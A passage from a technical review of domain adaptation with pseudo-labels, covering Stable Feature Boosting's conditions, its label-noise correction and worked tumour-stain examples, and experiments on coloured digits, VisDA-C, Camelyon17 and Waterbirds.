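Adaptation may still be harmless when a proof's conditions don't hold, because nearly all the conditions are sufficient and few are known to be necessary. Most of the proofs concern linear classifiers with two classes and fixed features. A deep network changes its features as it adapts, so a spurious feature that was Gaussian at the start may not stay Gaussian. A single counterexample is still enough to refute the claim that falling entropy, or even high initial accuracy, guarantees less reliance on a spurious feature.

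Starting accuracy, at least, can be estimated from few labels. A pathologist who labelled 200 random patches could estimate a true accuracy of 82% to within about five percentage points. But a hospital with those labels could also compare the original and adapted models on the same patches, without relying on these theorems.

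## Proofs about learning from a more robust predictor

A tumour classifier that trains on its own predictions learns from labels that contain its own mistakes about the stain. A second predictor that ignores the stain also makes mistakes, but they may be unrelated to the stain's colour. If so, they act as random noise in the pseudo-labels, and an algorithm can estimate and remove the effect of that noise. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduces such an algorithm, Stable Feature Boosting, and proves that under three conditions it approaches the best possible classifier for the new domain as the unlabelled data grow, even if the predictor that supplies the pseudo-labels is only slightly better than chance.

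In the proofs about self-training, adaptation succeeded when the spurious feature lost its influence. Stable Feature Boosting instead keeps the feature and relearns what it indicates. For example, if dark patches mostly contained tumour at the old hospitals but are mostly normal at the new one, a model can still use colour by learning that dark patches are now more likely to be normal.

### The three conditions

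Let $Y$ be 1 for a tumour patch and 0 for a normal one. Let $X_S$ be the stable feature, here the shape of the cell nuclei, and $X_U$ the spurious feature, here the colour of the stain.

1. $X_S$ is stable: $\Pr[Y=1|X_S]$ is the same in every domain.
2. $X_S$ is informative: it is not independent of $Y$ in the target domain.
3. $X_S$ and $X_U$ are independent given the label: among the tumour patches of a domain, shape carries no information about colour, and the same holds among the normal patches.

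Shape and colour can still correlate across all patches, because both may be related to tumour. The third condition only rules out any other link between them, such as a dark stain that makes nuclei look irregular.

Label shift usually breaks the first condition. Suppose a shape predictor gives irregular nuclei a 75% probability of tumour and regular nuclei 25%, which is correct where half the patches contain tumour. Now suppose that only 10% of patches at another hospital contain tumour, but each class looks the same as before. Then 30% of patches there have irregular nuclei, and the predictor's average output is 40%, so the algorithm would take the tumour rate to be 40% instead of 10%.

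Eastwood and colleagues suggest diabetes as an application. A predictor based on age and genetics could supply the labels for learning how to use glucose levels, even if the training data contained no glucose measurements. The third condition would then require age and genes to carry no information about glucose among people with diabetes. That seems doubtful, though it may be close enough to true for the method to help.

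### Correcting the pseudo-labels

Write $p$ for the shape predictor's probability $\Pr[Y=1|X_S]$. For the proof, Eastwood and colleagues draw each pseudo-label $\hat Y$ at random, so that it is 1 with probability $p$. Its accuracies on the two classes are

$\epsilon_0 = \Pr[\hat Y=0|Y=0], \qquad \epsilon_1 = \Pr[\hat Y=1|Y=1]$

Now take all the patches of one colour, and let $u = \Pr[Y=1|X_U]$ be the share of them that contain tumour. The tumour patches among them receive the label 1 with probability $\epsilon_1$, and the normal ones receive it by mistake with probability $1-\epsilon_0$. Because of the third condition, these rates are the same for every colour. Therefore

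$\Pr[\hat Y=1|X_U] = u\,\epsilon_1 + (1-u)(1-\epsilon_0)$

and solving for $u$ gives the correction:

$\Pr[Y=1|X_U] = \frac{\Pr[\hat Y=1|X_U] + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}$

A model trained to predict the pseudo-labels from colour estimates the first term on the right. The two accuracies would normally require true labels. Here they don't, because for a given shape the true label and the pseudo-label are independent draws with the same probability $p$, so both are 1 with probability $p^2$. Averaging over the target patches gives

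$\epsilon_1 = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}, \qquad \epsilon_0 = \frac{E[(1-p)^2]}{E[1-p]}$

The correction fails if its denominator, $\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1$, is zero. Eastwood and colleagues prove that $\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1$ exceeds 1 exactly when the stable feature is informative. Substituting the two expressions above shows that the denominator equals the variance of $p$ divided by $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of tumour patches. It is therefore zero only if the shape predictor gives every patch the same probability.

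### Adding the log-odds

The model still has to combine shape and colour. By Bayes' rule, independence given the label means that the evidence from the two features multiplies, which in log-odds becomes a sum:

$\text{logit}\Pr[Y=1|X_S,X_U] = \text{logit}\,p + \text{logit}\,u - \text{logit}\,\pi$

The last term subtracts the log-odds of the base rate $\pi$, which would otherwise be counted twice because $p$ and $u$ both include it. Suppose one patch in ten contains tumour and neither shape nor colour carries any information. The predictions from shape and from colour are then both 10%, and so is the prediction from the full rule. Without the subtraction, the rule would give 1.2%.

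### A worked example

Suppose the classes are equally common at the new hospital. Shape (1 for irregular nuclei) agrees with the label 75% of the time, and colour (1 for a dark stain) agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Colour is the better predictor if the model reverses it, because the reversed colour agrees with the label 90% of the time.

The shape predictor's probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Labels drawn from them are right with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$, so $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are both 0.625 and the denominator is 0.25. Ten percent of the dark patches contain tumour, so the share labelled 1 is $0.1\times0.625 + 0.9\times0.375 = 0.40$. This is the raw estimate for a dark patch, and the corrected estimate is $(0.40-0.375)/0.25 = 0.10$.

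The raw estimate is on the correct side of one half but too weak to change any decision. A dark patch with irregular nuclei has log-odds of 1.10 from shape. Adding the raw $-0.41$ from colour leaves 0.69, or a 67% probability of tumour. Adding the corrected $-2.20$ gives $-1.10$, or 25%, which is the true share of tumours among such patches. Without the correction, shape determines the joint model's prediction whenever the two cues conflict, and accuracy stays at 75%. The correction raises accuracy to 90% because colour then determines the prediction in those cases, with a dark patch counting as evidence against tumour.

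The correction requires more data, because dividing by 0.25 also multiplies the sampling error by four. Eastwood and colleagues put the method's efficiency, relative to true labels, at $\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1$, which is 25% here. A direct calculation for this example gives a lower efficiency. Matching the precision of 100 true labels on dark patches takes about 4,300 randomly drawn pseudo-labels, or about 930 if the model trains on the probabilities themselves. Unlabelled patches are usually cheap enough for this to be acceptable.

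### The algorithm

The practical version uses probabilities instead of random draws. It starts from a calibrated shape predictor and $n$ unlabelled target patches:

1. Give each patch $i$ the soft pseudo-label $p_i$, the shape predictor's probability of tumour.
2. Add up these labels to get $n_1$, the estimated number of tumour patches.
3. Estimate the label accuracies as $\hat\epsilon_1 = \sum p_i^2/n_1$ and $\hat\epsilon_0 = \sum(1-p_i)^2/(n-n_1)$.
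4. Train a classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from colour alone.
5. Apply the correction to its output, and replace any result below 0 by 0 and any result above 1 by 1.
6. Add the log-odds from shape and colour, and subtract those of the estimated base rate $n_1/n$.

If the classifier in step 4 converges to the true probability of the pseudo-label as $n$ grows, the output of step 6 converges to the true probability of tumour given both features. This guarantee holds however far apart the domains are, provided the three conditions hold, whereas the bounds for gradual self-training get worse as the domains move apart. The guarantee gives no error bound for a finite number of patches. The conditions also imply that, with unlimited data, the corrected values in step 5 lie between 0 and 1. Frequent clipping on a large sample therefore suggests that one of the conditions has failed or that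 the shape predictor is badly calibrated.

If the joint model were trained directly in step 4, using colour could not lower the loss, because the shape predictor already fits its own pseudo-labels. When colour contributes zero log-odds, the joint prediction for every patch equals its soft label, so the gradient is zero. Eastwood and colleagues prove that ignoring colour in this way minimises the loss.

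Calibration matters because steps 3 and 6 use the shape predictor's probabilities as well as its labels. Suppose the predictor in the worked example is overconfident and gives 95% and 5% instead of 75% and 25%. The estimated label accuracy rises from 62.5% to 90.5%, and the corrected estimate for dark patches becomes 28%. Shape now has log-odds of 2.94 against 0.96 for colour, so the joint model follows shape and its accuracy stays at 75%. An underconfident predictor causes the opposite error. With 60% and 40%, the corrected estimate is $-0.5$, which step 5 turns into 0, so the model assigns zero probability of tumour to every dark patch, although one in ten contains it. Eastwood and colleagues calibrate the predictor by dividing its log-odds by a constant chosen on data from the training or validation domains. That constant is right for the new hospital only if the shape feature is stable.

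They also tried several rounds, using the joint model's predictions as the next set of pseudo-labels. On coloured digits, accuracy rose from 71% without adaptation to 88% after three rounds. But the guarantee no longer holds from the second round on, because the pseudo-labels then depend on colour and their errors are no longer independent of it. The procedure starts to resemble self-training.

With more than two classes, a confusion matrix of error rates replaces $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$. The correction inverts this matrix, so the shape predictor must separate all the classes. If it always assigns two tumour subtypes the same probability, the matrix has two identical columns and no inverse. The pseudo-labels then contain no information about how colour distinguishes the subtypes.

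Shape and colour are not already separated in real images, so Eastwood and colleagues train a network on several labelled domains to produce both sets of features. They penalise the network when the relation between the stable features and the label varies across domains, and when the two sets are dependent given the label. The method requires this training, so a hospital cannot add it to an arbitrary existing classifier, though it can add Tent. Many practical methods take their labels from a frozen copy or a running average of the model itself. Such a teacher usually depends on colour too, so the theorem does not apply to it.

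### When a condition fails

Two small counterexamples show that the second and third conditions cannot simply be dropped. Let $X_S$ and $X_U$ be independent fair coins. In one domain the label is 1 when both coins are 1, and in another it is 1 when $X_S$ is 1 and $X_U$ is 0. When $X_U$ is 0, the label is therefore never 1 in the first domain and is 1 half the time in the second. But the two domains have the same unlabelled data and the same $\Pr[Y=1|X_S]$, which is one half when $X_S$ is 1 and zero otherwise, so no method that receives only these inputs can tell them apart. Stable Feature Boosting would estimate a 25% chance that the label is 1 for either value of $X_U$ and treat $X_U$ as uninformative. It would then leave the stable predictions unchanged, which does no harm but misses the gain available from using $X_U$.

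In the other counterexample, the label equals $X_U$ in one domain and the result of a third, unrelated coin flip in another. The stable predictor's probability is one half for every input in both domains, so it is uninformative and the correction would divide by zero.

Other failures do cause harm. Suppose the shape predictor again gives 75% and 25%, dark and light patches are equally common, and shape and colour have the same value on 70% of the new patches. The algorithm then estimates that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the joint model follows colour. Three quite different situations produce exactly these unlabelled data:

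| Situation at the new hospital | Accuracy of shape alone | Accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 75% | 90% |
| Colour is a noisy copy of shape, with no further relation to tumour | 75% | 60% |
| The relation between shape and tumour has reversed | 25% | 10% |

Independence fails in the second situation, for example when a stain makes nuclei look irregular wherever it is dark. The pseudo-labels then agree with colour partly because the same stain influences both, and the algorithm wrongly counts this agreement as evidence about tumours. Accuracy falls because of the correction. The raw estimate of 60% for dark patches would have been too weak to outweigh shape, and accuracy would have stayed at 75%. In the third situation, the supposedly robust predictor is systematically wrong, and the second model reproduces its error more consistently than the predictor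 did.

Eastwood and colleagues argue that the correction should usually help even without independence. They let the label accuracies vary with colour and define $Z = \epsilon_0(X_U) - \epsilon_1(X_U)$. An uncorrected colour classifier can differ from the best one only where

$\left|\Pr[Y=1|X_U] - \tfrac12\right| \le \frac{|Z|}{2(\epsilon_0(X_U)+\epsilon_1(X_U)-1)}$

For the corrected classifier, $|Z - E[Z]|$ replaces $|Z|$. A quantity is usually closer to its own mean than to zero, so the corrected classifier should differ from the best one less often. They acknowledge that this is not a rigorous proof. The argument also covers only the classifier that uses colour alone. In the worked example, that classifier makes the same decisions with the raw 0.40 as with the corrected 0.10, and the whole gain arises because the joint model gives colour more weight. When colour is a noisy copy of shape,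 the same increase in weight causes the loss.

Their experiments include one synthetic dataset in which $X_U$ depends directly on $X_S$, and adaptation still came close to the best possible accuracy. They suggest that the violation may have been weak, or that a weaker condition may be enough. The network may instead have restored the condition by combining the two features. $X_U$ is the exclusive-or of $X_S$ and a noisy copy of the label, so it is 1 when those two differ. Taking the exclusive-or of $X_U$ and $X_S$ recovers the noisy copy, which is independent of $X_S$ given the label. The network could have learned this combination because it receives both features and trains with a penalty on dependence.

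### Co-training and learning from noisy labels

Co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998, also relies on two sets of features that are independent given the label. At the new hospital, it would start with a few labelled patches, train one classifier on shape and another on colour, and then use each to label patches for the other over many rounds. Stable Feature Boosting trains only the colour classifier, normally in a single round, and takes its labelled data from other hospitals. The stability condition lets it work without labels from the new hospital. This saves a pathologist's time, but it also removes a way to detect that the relation between shape and tumour has reversed, which twenty labelled patches would probably be enough to show.

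The correction belongs to the study of learning from noisy labels. A standard model in that field assumes that each class has a fixed rate of wrong labels, regardless of the input. Independence given the label means that the pseudo-labels fit this model. Eastwood and colleagues point out that earlier work had shown learning to be possible in this model if and only if $\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1>1$. Methods for noisy labels commonly assume that the error rates are known, which is unrealistic without true labels from the new domain. With pseudo-labels, the rates can be computed from the predictor's own probabilities, provided these are calibrated. An existing technique, the method of unbiased estimators, builds a closely related correction into the training loss. Eastwood and colleagues apply theirs after training, so it works with any classifier that predicts the pseudo-labels with calibrated probabilities.

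### An extension to graphs

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution*, apply the theorem to graphs such as molecules, in which the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Their model extracts two parts from each graph, an invariant subgraph $C$ in the role of shape and a variant subgraph in the role of colour. They train it to prefer invariant subgraphs that are both necessary and sufficient for the label. Under assumptions about the causes of the label, the probability that a subgraph $c$ has this property for a label $y$ is at least

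$\frac{P(Y=y|C=c)-P(Y=y)}{1-P(C=c)}$

If half of all graphs contain the subgraph, half have the label, and 90% of the graphs with the subgraph have the label, the bound is 80%. Chen, Cai and colleagues also use the variant part because some classes have no such subgraph.

Chen, Cai and colleagues' version departs from the theorem of Eastwood and colleagues in two places. First, the combination rule adds the log-odds of the base rate instead of subtracting them. This makes no difference when the classes are equally common, but with a 10% base rate and two uninformative features it gives 0.14% instead of 10%. Second, the algorithm uses the most probable class as the pseudo-label, but its accuracy formula assumes that the label is drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. In the worked example, the most probable class is right 75% of the time, and the raw estimate for dark patches is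 0.30. With the accuracy of random draws, 0.625, the correction gives $-0.30$, which is not a probability. With the correct accuracy, 0.75, it gives 0.10 as before. Chen, Cai and colleagues report better results than existing methods on six benchmarks, but if their program follows the printed equations, those results are not evidence for the theorem.

### Pseudo-labels for choosing a model

Pseudo-labels can also help choose between models without being used to train any of them. *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wang, 2023) studies kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible curve and penalises irregularity. The best penalty size depends on where the inputs lie, so one chosen on source data may be wrong for the target.

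Wang splits the labelled source data in half, training candidate models with different penalties on one half and an imputing model on the other. The imputing model assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled target inputs, and the method selects the candidate that fits them best. In one simulation, five-sixths of the source inputs fell in the left half of an interval and five-sixths of the target inputs fell in the right half. A medium penalty was best on the source, with an excess error of 0.013 against 0.021 for a small penalty. On the target, the small penalty was better, with 0.017 against 0.024. Selection by pseudo-labels did about as well as selection by the true responses, although the imputing model was too irregular to use for prediction.

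An inaccurate imputing model can still select well because random and systematic errors have different effects. Its random errors affect all the candidates in a similar way and largely cancel, while a systematic error can favour the wrong candidate. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, extend the method to classification and bound the cost of imperfect labels. Leaving out constants and one smaller term, the bound is

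$\frac{1}{n_0}\Big(\tilde\sigma^2\log^2\frac{m}{\delta} + \sum_{i=1}^{n_0} B_i^2\Big)$

where $n_0$ is the number of target inputs, $m$ the number of candidates, $\tilde\sigma$ the size of the random errors, $B_i$ the systematic error at input $i$, and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. If the random errors at different inputs are independent, the first term shrinks towards zero as $n_0$ grows. A systematic error of 0.1 at every input adds 0.01 however many inputs there are. Weill and Wang therefore recommend a very small penalty for the imputing model, which makes its predictions noisier but less biased. In a simulation with 16,000 source examples, the excess risk of the selected model was 0.011 when the imputing model had a penalty of $10^{-5}$, and 0.114 when it had a penalty of $10^{-3}$.

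The main theorem in both papers expresses the severity of the shift as an effective sample size, the number of labelled target examples that the $n$ source examples are worth:

$n_{\text{eff}} = \sup\{t\le n : t\,\Sigma_0 \preceq n\,\Sigma + c\,I\}$

$\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_0$ are matrices of the average squares and products of the features in the source and the target, and $c$ doesn't depend on $n$. Up to logarithmic factors, the method does as well as if it had $n_{\text{eff}}$ labelled target examples, provided there are enough unlabelled ones. With a single feature whose average square is four times as large in the target, $n$ source examples are worth about $n/4$ target examples. In a harder case, with source inputs spread evenly over an interval and all target inputs at one point, they are worth roughly $\sqrt n$, so 10,000 source examples are worth about 100 target examples.

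These results assume a pure covariate shift, so the imputing model may use every feature, including colour. It has no protection if the relationship between the stain and the label has changed, given everything else in the image.

Weill and Wang also tried the selection principle on Camelyon17, which their theory does not cover. They fine-tuned a large pretrained image model on about 300,000 patches from three hospitals and used pseudo-labels to decide when to stop. The pseudo-labels came from a separate copy of the model, trained on about 34,000 held-out patches from the same three hospitals, and covered half the patches from a fourth hospital. The other half was the test set. Over three runs, the average log loss at the fourth hospital was 2.09 with the usual approach of stopping where the loss on source data was lowest, 0.82 with stopping by pseudo-labels, and 0.43 with stopping by the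 true labels.

Selecting models with the pseudo-labels worked better than source validation in every run, but the selected models were still poor. The classes are balanced, so a model that gives every patch a 50% probability of tumour has a log loss of 0.69, and only one of the three selected models had a lower loss. In the run where the choice was best, the selected model's accuracy was 73%, compared with 53% for the model selected by source validation. Even in that run, its log loss on the patches used for selection was 0.35 when measured against the pseudo-labels, but 0.66 against the true labels. The imputing model had learned from the same hospitals as the candidates and may have shared some of their errors, which would make them look better than they were. In another run, the model selected with the pseudo-labels had been trained for 13 passes through the data, although the best one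 came after two.

Weill and Wang say this experiment is not evidence for their theorem, because differences in stain and scanner probably change more than the distribution of the inputs. Labels from one additional hospital may be a more reliable guide. Eastwood and colleagues trained a smaller network in the ordinary way, with a lower learning rate, and used such labels to choose when to stop. Their network reached about 90% accuracy at the same test hospital.

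## Experiments with planted biases and planted label errors

In an artificial dataset, researchers can set the strength of a bias and the number of label errors. For example, they can colour handwritten digits so that colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one domain and 10% in another, or replace a chosen share of the pseudo-labels with wrong ones. If they change only one of these quantities and accuracy changes, they know the cause. At a real hospital, nobody knows exactly how much a tumour classifier relies on the stain, or which of its pseudo-labels are wrong.

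### Coloured digits

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* uses a coloured version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The model has to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. Eastwood and colleagues flip a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in every domain, and then colour each digit red or green. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training domains, so an ordinary model learns to rely mostly on colour.

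They tested each model in eleven domains, ranging from one where colour always agrees with the label to one where it never does. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, in seven of them. "Self-trained" means the model updated all its layers on its own pseudo-labels. The invariant model comes from a training method that penalises features whose relation to the label varies between training domains, so it relies mainly on shape.

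| Colour agrees with label | Ordinary model | Ordinary, self-trained | Invariant model | Invariant, self-trained | Stable Feature Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5 | 100.0 | 70.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 90% | 88.5 | 90.0 | 70.3 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| 70% | 70.6 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 50.1 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 |
| 30% | 34.7 | 30.1 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| 10% | 16.4 | 9.9 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 88.7 |
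| 0% | 7.6 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 98.2 | 98.9 |

In all eleven domains, the ordinary model's accuracy after self-training is within half a percentage point of the rate at which colour agrees with the label. The simplest explanation is that the model, which at first followed colour in most cases and shape in a few, stopped using shape after training on its own labels. Self-training raised accuracy in the three domains where colour agrees with the label at least 80% of the time and lowered it in the other eight. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.0% where the agreement rate is 90%, and fell from 16.4% to 9.9% where it is 10%.

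Smaller updates did less harm but also helped less. Updating only the last layer changed accuracy from 16.4% to 16.2% in the misleading domain and from 88.5% to 88.6% in the helpful one. T3A, which rebuilds the template for each class, had accuracies of 13.8% and 88.9%, respectively.

The invariant model gained a lot from self-training at both extremes and lost accuracy in the middle. A rough calculation suggests why, assuming that 70% of its pseudo-labels are right and that the errors are unrelated to colour. Where colour misleads nine times in ten, reversed colour matches 66% of the pseudo-labels, so the model can learn to use colour in reverse, which is a better cue than shape. Where colour agrees with the label 60% of the time, it matches 54% of the pseudo-labels. If repeated training amplifies even this weak link, the model moves from a cue that is right about 70% of the time to one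 that is right 60% of the time. Self-training lowered accuracy in that domain from 69.9% to 63.3% and made it vary much more between runs.

Stable Feature Boosting never retrains its shape predictor, so adaptation cannot erase what that predictor learned about shape. The method did about as well as the self-trained invariant model in the extreme domains, and it was never more than two points below the unadapted invariant model in the middle domains.

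The accuracies before adaptation in the table are probably too high. Eastwood and colleagues followed earlier work on these digits and chose the original models' settings using labelled data from the target domain, which they call "far from ideal". A hospital without labels could not do this. But they chose the adaptation settings using only the training domains, so their use of target labels affects the accuracies before adaptation more than the changes that followed.

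### Which parts of Stable Feature Boosting matter

Eastwood and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time, in the domain where colour misleads nine times in ten. The shape predictor alone reached 70.6% accuracy. One round of pseudo-labelling, without correction for wrong labels, raised this to 78.0%. Adding the correction gave 83.4%, calibrating the shape predictor instead gave 80.6%, and doing both gave 84.9%. With five rounds, accuracy reached 88.7%, close to the 89.0% from adapting with true labels.

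These figures are averages over three runs. The standard errors for a single round were between 2 and 3.5 points, so the order of the smaller steps is uncertain. Calibrating the colour classifier to the pseudo-labels had no clear benefit. With the correction and a calibrated shape predictor already in place, it changed accuracy from 84.9% to 84.4%.

The uncorrected method gained seven points here but nothing in the earlier worked example with nuclei and stain. This is probably because every patch in that example had one of only two shape scores, both too far from the boundary for a weak colour signal to change the prediction. Real digits have a range of shape scores, so a weak signal can change the prediction for those near the boundary.

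The result also depends on how the network learns the shape predictor. Eastwood and colleagues tried four training methods, and three of them reached a final accuracy of about 88% or 89%. The fourth started at 67.0%, only two points below the next lowest, but ended at 77.0% and varied widely between runs, possibly because its shape predictor still depended a little on colour and so its errors no longer fitted the theory.

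They also simulated two simpler datasets in which the best possible accuracy is 90%. Stable Feature Boosting's accuracy rose from about 75% to 89.2% on the first and 88.6% on the second, even though the second breaks the independence assumption. An ordinary model scored 9.9% on the first dataset both before and after self-training, because it already followed the spurious feature completely and self-training could not increase that reliance.

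### When self-training removes the colour bias

Chen and colleagues coloured digits too, but in their main experiment self-training made the model more accurate. They kept all ten digit classes and divided a continuous range of shades into ten bands, one for each digit. In the source domain, 95% of the images had a shade from their own digit's band and the rest had a random shade. All target images had random shades, so colour gave no information about the digit but was not systematically matched to a wrong digit either. Entropy minimisation raised accuracy on the target from 82% to 91%.

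They then increased the share of matching shades in the source from 95% to 97%. The new model was 98% accurate on the source but only 72% accurate on the target. Entropy minimisation lowered target accuracy to 67%, whereas it had raised it by nine points when the share was 95%. With fewer exceptions to the colour rule, learning shape did less to improve the model's accuracy in training.

Chen and colleagues conclude that self-training needs a reasonably accurate starting model. But the 97% model was less accurate on the target and probably also more reliant on colour, so the experiment can't show which caused the failure. They also trained on the target for 300 passes in the successful case and 50 in the failed one.

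Comparing the experiment of Chen and colleagues with the digit experiment of Eastwood and colleagues supports the view that the starting model matters. Eastwood and colleagues also tested a domain where colour is uninformative, and self-training lowered the ordinary model's accuracy there from 52.5% to 50.1%. Shape predicted their labels imperfectly, so their model had learned to use it only a little. In the experiment of Chen and colleagues, shape determines the label, and the successful model had learned to recognise most digits by shape before it was adapted to the target domain.

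Chen and colleagues also checked whether self-training worked for the reason their theory gives. They used a two-class version of the digits, on which adaptation raised accuracy from 94% to 96%. They recoloured each of 10,000 test digits in 1,000 random shades. According to the theory, training should move a digit's average score further from the decision boundary, on the same side, and make the score vary less with shade. Both predictions held for 93% of the digits.

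Adaptation corrected 349 digits and made 86 new mistakes. In 271 of the corrections, as the theory predicts, the digit's shape had favoured the right class, but its shade happened to favour the wrong one and had decided the prediction. The theory also accounts for 45 of the new mistakes, where the shape had favoured the wrong class and the model had been right only because the shade happened to favour the right one. Removing the influence of colour therefore helps only if colour had caused more errors than it prevented.

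The same approach worked on photographs of faces. Using CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Chen and colleagues built a source set of 1,250 blond men and 1,749 women who were not blond, so that hair colour predicted gender perfectly. The target set was 57,000 photographs with the natural mix of hair colours. Accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, and most of the corrected predictions were for photographs of blond women, men who were not blond, or people with hats or unusual hairstyles. But the model also kept training on the labelled source photographs, which test-time adaptation can't do, and those labels may have helped keep the model accurate.

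### Pseudo-labels with a chosen error rate

In the experiments on digits and faces, the researchers set the bias, which then led to wrong pseudo-labels. In *Analysis of Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation*, Schlachter, Fuss and Yang (2025) set the label errors directly. They trained a classifier on computer renderings of objects and adapted it to 55,388 photographs from VisDA-C, a dataset with twelve classes such as bus, horse and plant. The model received the photographs in batches of 64, each batch only once. For every run, they chose what share of the photographs would get a pseudo-label and what share of those labels would be correct.

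The two domains also contain different classes. In the "missing classes" scenario, only six of the twelve classes from training occur in the photographs. In the "new classes" scenario, the photographs contain the six classes from training and six new ones, which the model should label "unknown". The third scenario combines both changes. The measure for the first scenario is accuracy. The measure for the other two is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on known and unknown classes, which is low if either accuracy is low.

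Schlachter and colleagues compared cross-entropy with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the model's internal representations of images with the same pseudo-label and pushes the others apart. They combined the contrastive loss with a term that separates the outputs for known and unknown classes. The table gives the scores, in percent, when every image has a pseudo-label.

| Scenario and loss | No adaptation | 30% correct | 50% correct | 70% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
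|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing classes, cross-entropy | 17.1 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 35.1 | 82.0 | 91.9 |
| Missing classes, contrastive | 17.1 | 17.9 | 19.0 | 23.4 | 33.1 | 75.6 |
| New classes, cross-entropy | 31.7 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 33.4 | 66.7 | 76.8 |
| New classes, contrastive | 31.7 | 45.5 | 56.3 | 64.1 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Both, cross-entropy | 26.9 | 8.9 | 21.5 | 46.4 | 76.5 | 82.5 |
| Both, contrastive | 26.9 | 36.9 | 48.0 | 58.6 | 68.2 | 71.1 |

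Cross-entropy needed about 70% correct labels to beat the unadapted model in all three scenarios. With new classes, 70% correct labels helped only if at least 70% of the photographs had a label. When half the labels were wrong, cross-entropy made the model worse in every scenario, because the adapted model classified nearly everything as unknown.

The contrastive loss worked even when only 30% of the labels were correct, provided at least 40% of the photographs were labeled. But when classes were missing, the benefit was small, between 0.1 and 5.2 points, and in that case cross-entropy was already better with 70% of the labels correct.

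### Accuracy against quantity

Discarding uncertain pseudo-labels leaves fewer labels, but the remaining ones are usually more accurate. Schlachter and colleagues conclude that this is generally worthwhile. With missing classes and cross-entropy, the score was 35.1% when all the photographs were labelled with 70% accuracy. It was 70.9% when only a tenth were labelled, with 90% accuracy, even though this gave about one-eighth as many correct labels.

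With missing classes and the contrastive loss, adding more labels of the same quality lowered the score. When 70% of the labels were correct, the score was 48.1% with a tenth of the photographs labelled and 23.4% with all of them labelled.

Using many noisy labels instead of a few correct ones gave a smaller advantage when the photographs contained new classes. Adaptation with the contrastive loss gave a score of 56.3% when every photograph was labelled but half the labels were wrong, and 54.7% when only a tenth of the photographs were labelled, all correctly. Keeping only the most confident predictions could therefore discard useful information, depending on the loss and on which classes are present.

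### Where the wrong labels go

Schlachter and colleagues chose which photographs to mislabel by ranking them all by the entropy of the unadapted model's predictions. Very low entropy counted as a confident prediction of a known class, and very high entropy as a confident "unknown". Photographs nearest these two extremes received correct labels, and those in between received wrong ones. The wrong label was usually the most probable class after the true one, according to the model's predictions. If that class's probability fell below a threshold, the wrong label was "unknown" instead. They chose the threshold to imitate two existing methods, which tend to mistake known objects for unknown ones.

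The choice of wrong label had a large effect. In one test with missing classes, the contrastive loss and half the labels wrong, replacing "unknown" as a wrong label with incorrect known classes raised the score from 19.0% to 41.4%, with the same number of errors. That was higher than the 33.1% reached with 90% correct labels under the original rule. Because the damage depends on which wrong labels are assigned as well as how many, a figure such as "70% correct" is not a general safety threshold.

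Giving the clearest cases correct labels is also optimistic when a model relies on a spurious feature. A classifier that has learned to associate dark stain with tumour may be most confident when it mislabels dark normal patches as tumour, and a confidence filter would then keep those wrong labels.

Schlachter and colleagues also held label accuracy constant during adaptation in their simulation. They measured how much harm a given set of errors does, but their design excluded the feedback between model and labels that occurs in real self-training.

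### A biased teacher and a different student

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) trained a weaker image model (the teacher) on labelled images, then used its pseudo-labels to train a stronger one (the student). One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows waterbirds mostly against water and landbirds mostly against land, and only 5% of its original training images break this pattern. The researchers planted bias by varying the share of these minority images in the teacher's labelled data and, independently, in the student's unlabelled data. The test images were always balanced.

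When the teacher was trained on balanced data, having more minority images in the unlabelled set increased the student's advantage over the teacher in all ten pairs of models on Waterbirds. But if the teacher was trained on biased data, balancing the unlabelled set reduced the student's advantage in seven of the ten pairs on Waterbirds and in eight or nine of ten on the three other datasets. The teacher and the test images stayed the same, so a smaller advantage means the student became less accurate.

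Liu and colleagues explain this with a regression model. Let $\eta_\ell$, $\eta_u$ and $\eta_t$ be the minority share in the labelled, unlabelled and test data. If there are plenty of unlabelled data and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, the part of the error that comes from the spurious feature is proportional to

$(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 \text{ for the teacher}, \qquad (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 \text{ for the student.}$

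If the teacher's data contain 5% minority images and the test data 50%, the teacher's error term is $0.45^2$, or about 0.20. A student that learns from unlabelled data with 5% minority images has an error term of zero, but with 50% minority images it has the same error term as the teacher. This is because the teacher's errors largely cancel out in a mix of groups like the one it learned from, just as a fitted line is most accurate near the average of the data it was fitted to.

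Chen and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their results that practitioners should self-train on large, diverse datasets to reduce bias. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Chen and colleagues' model updates its labels as it learns and can gradually lose the bias, while Liu and colleagues' teacher never changes. But more diverse unlabelled data evidently do not always help when a biased model supplies the labels.

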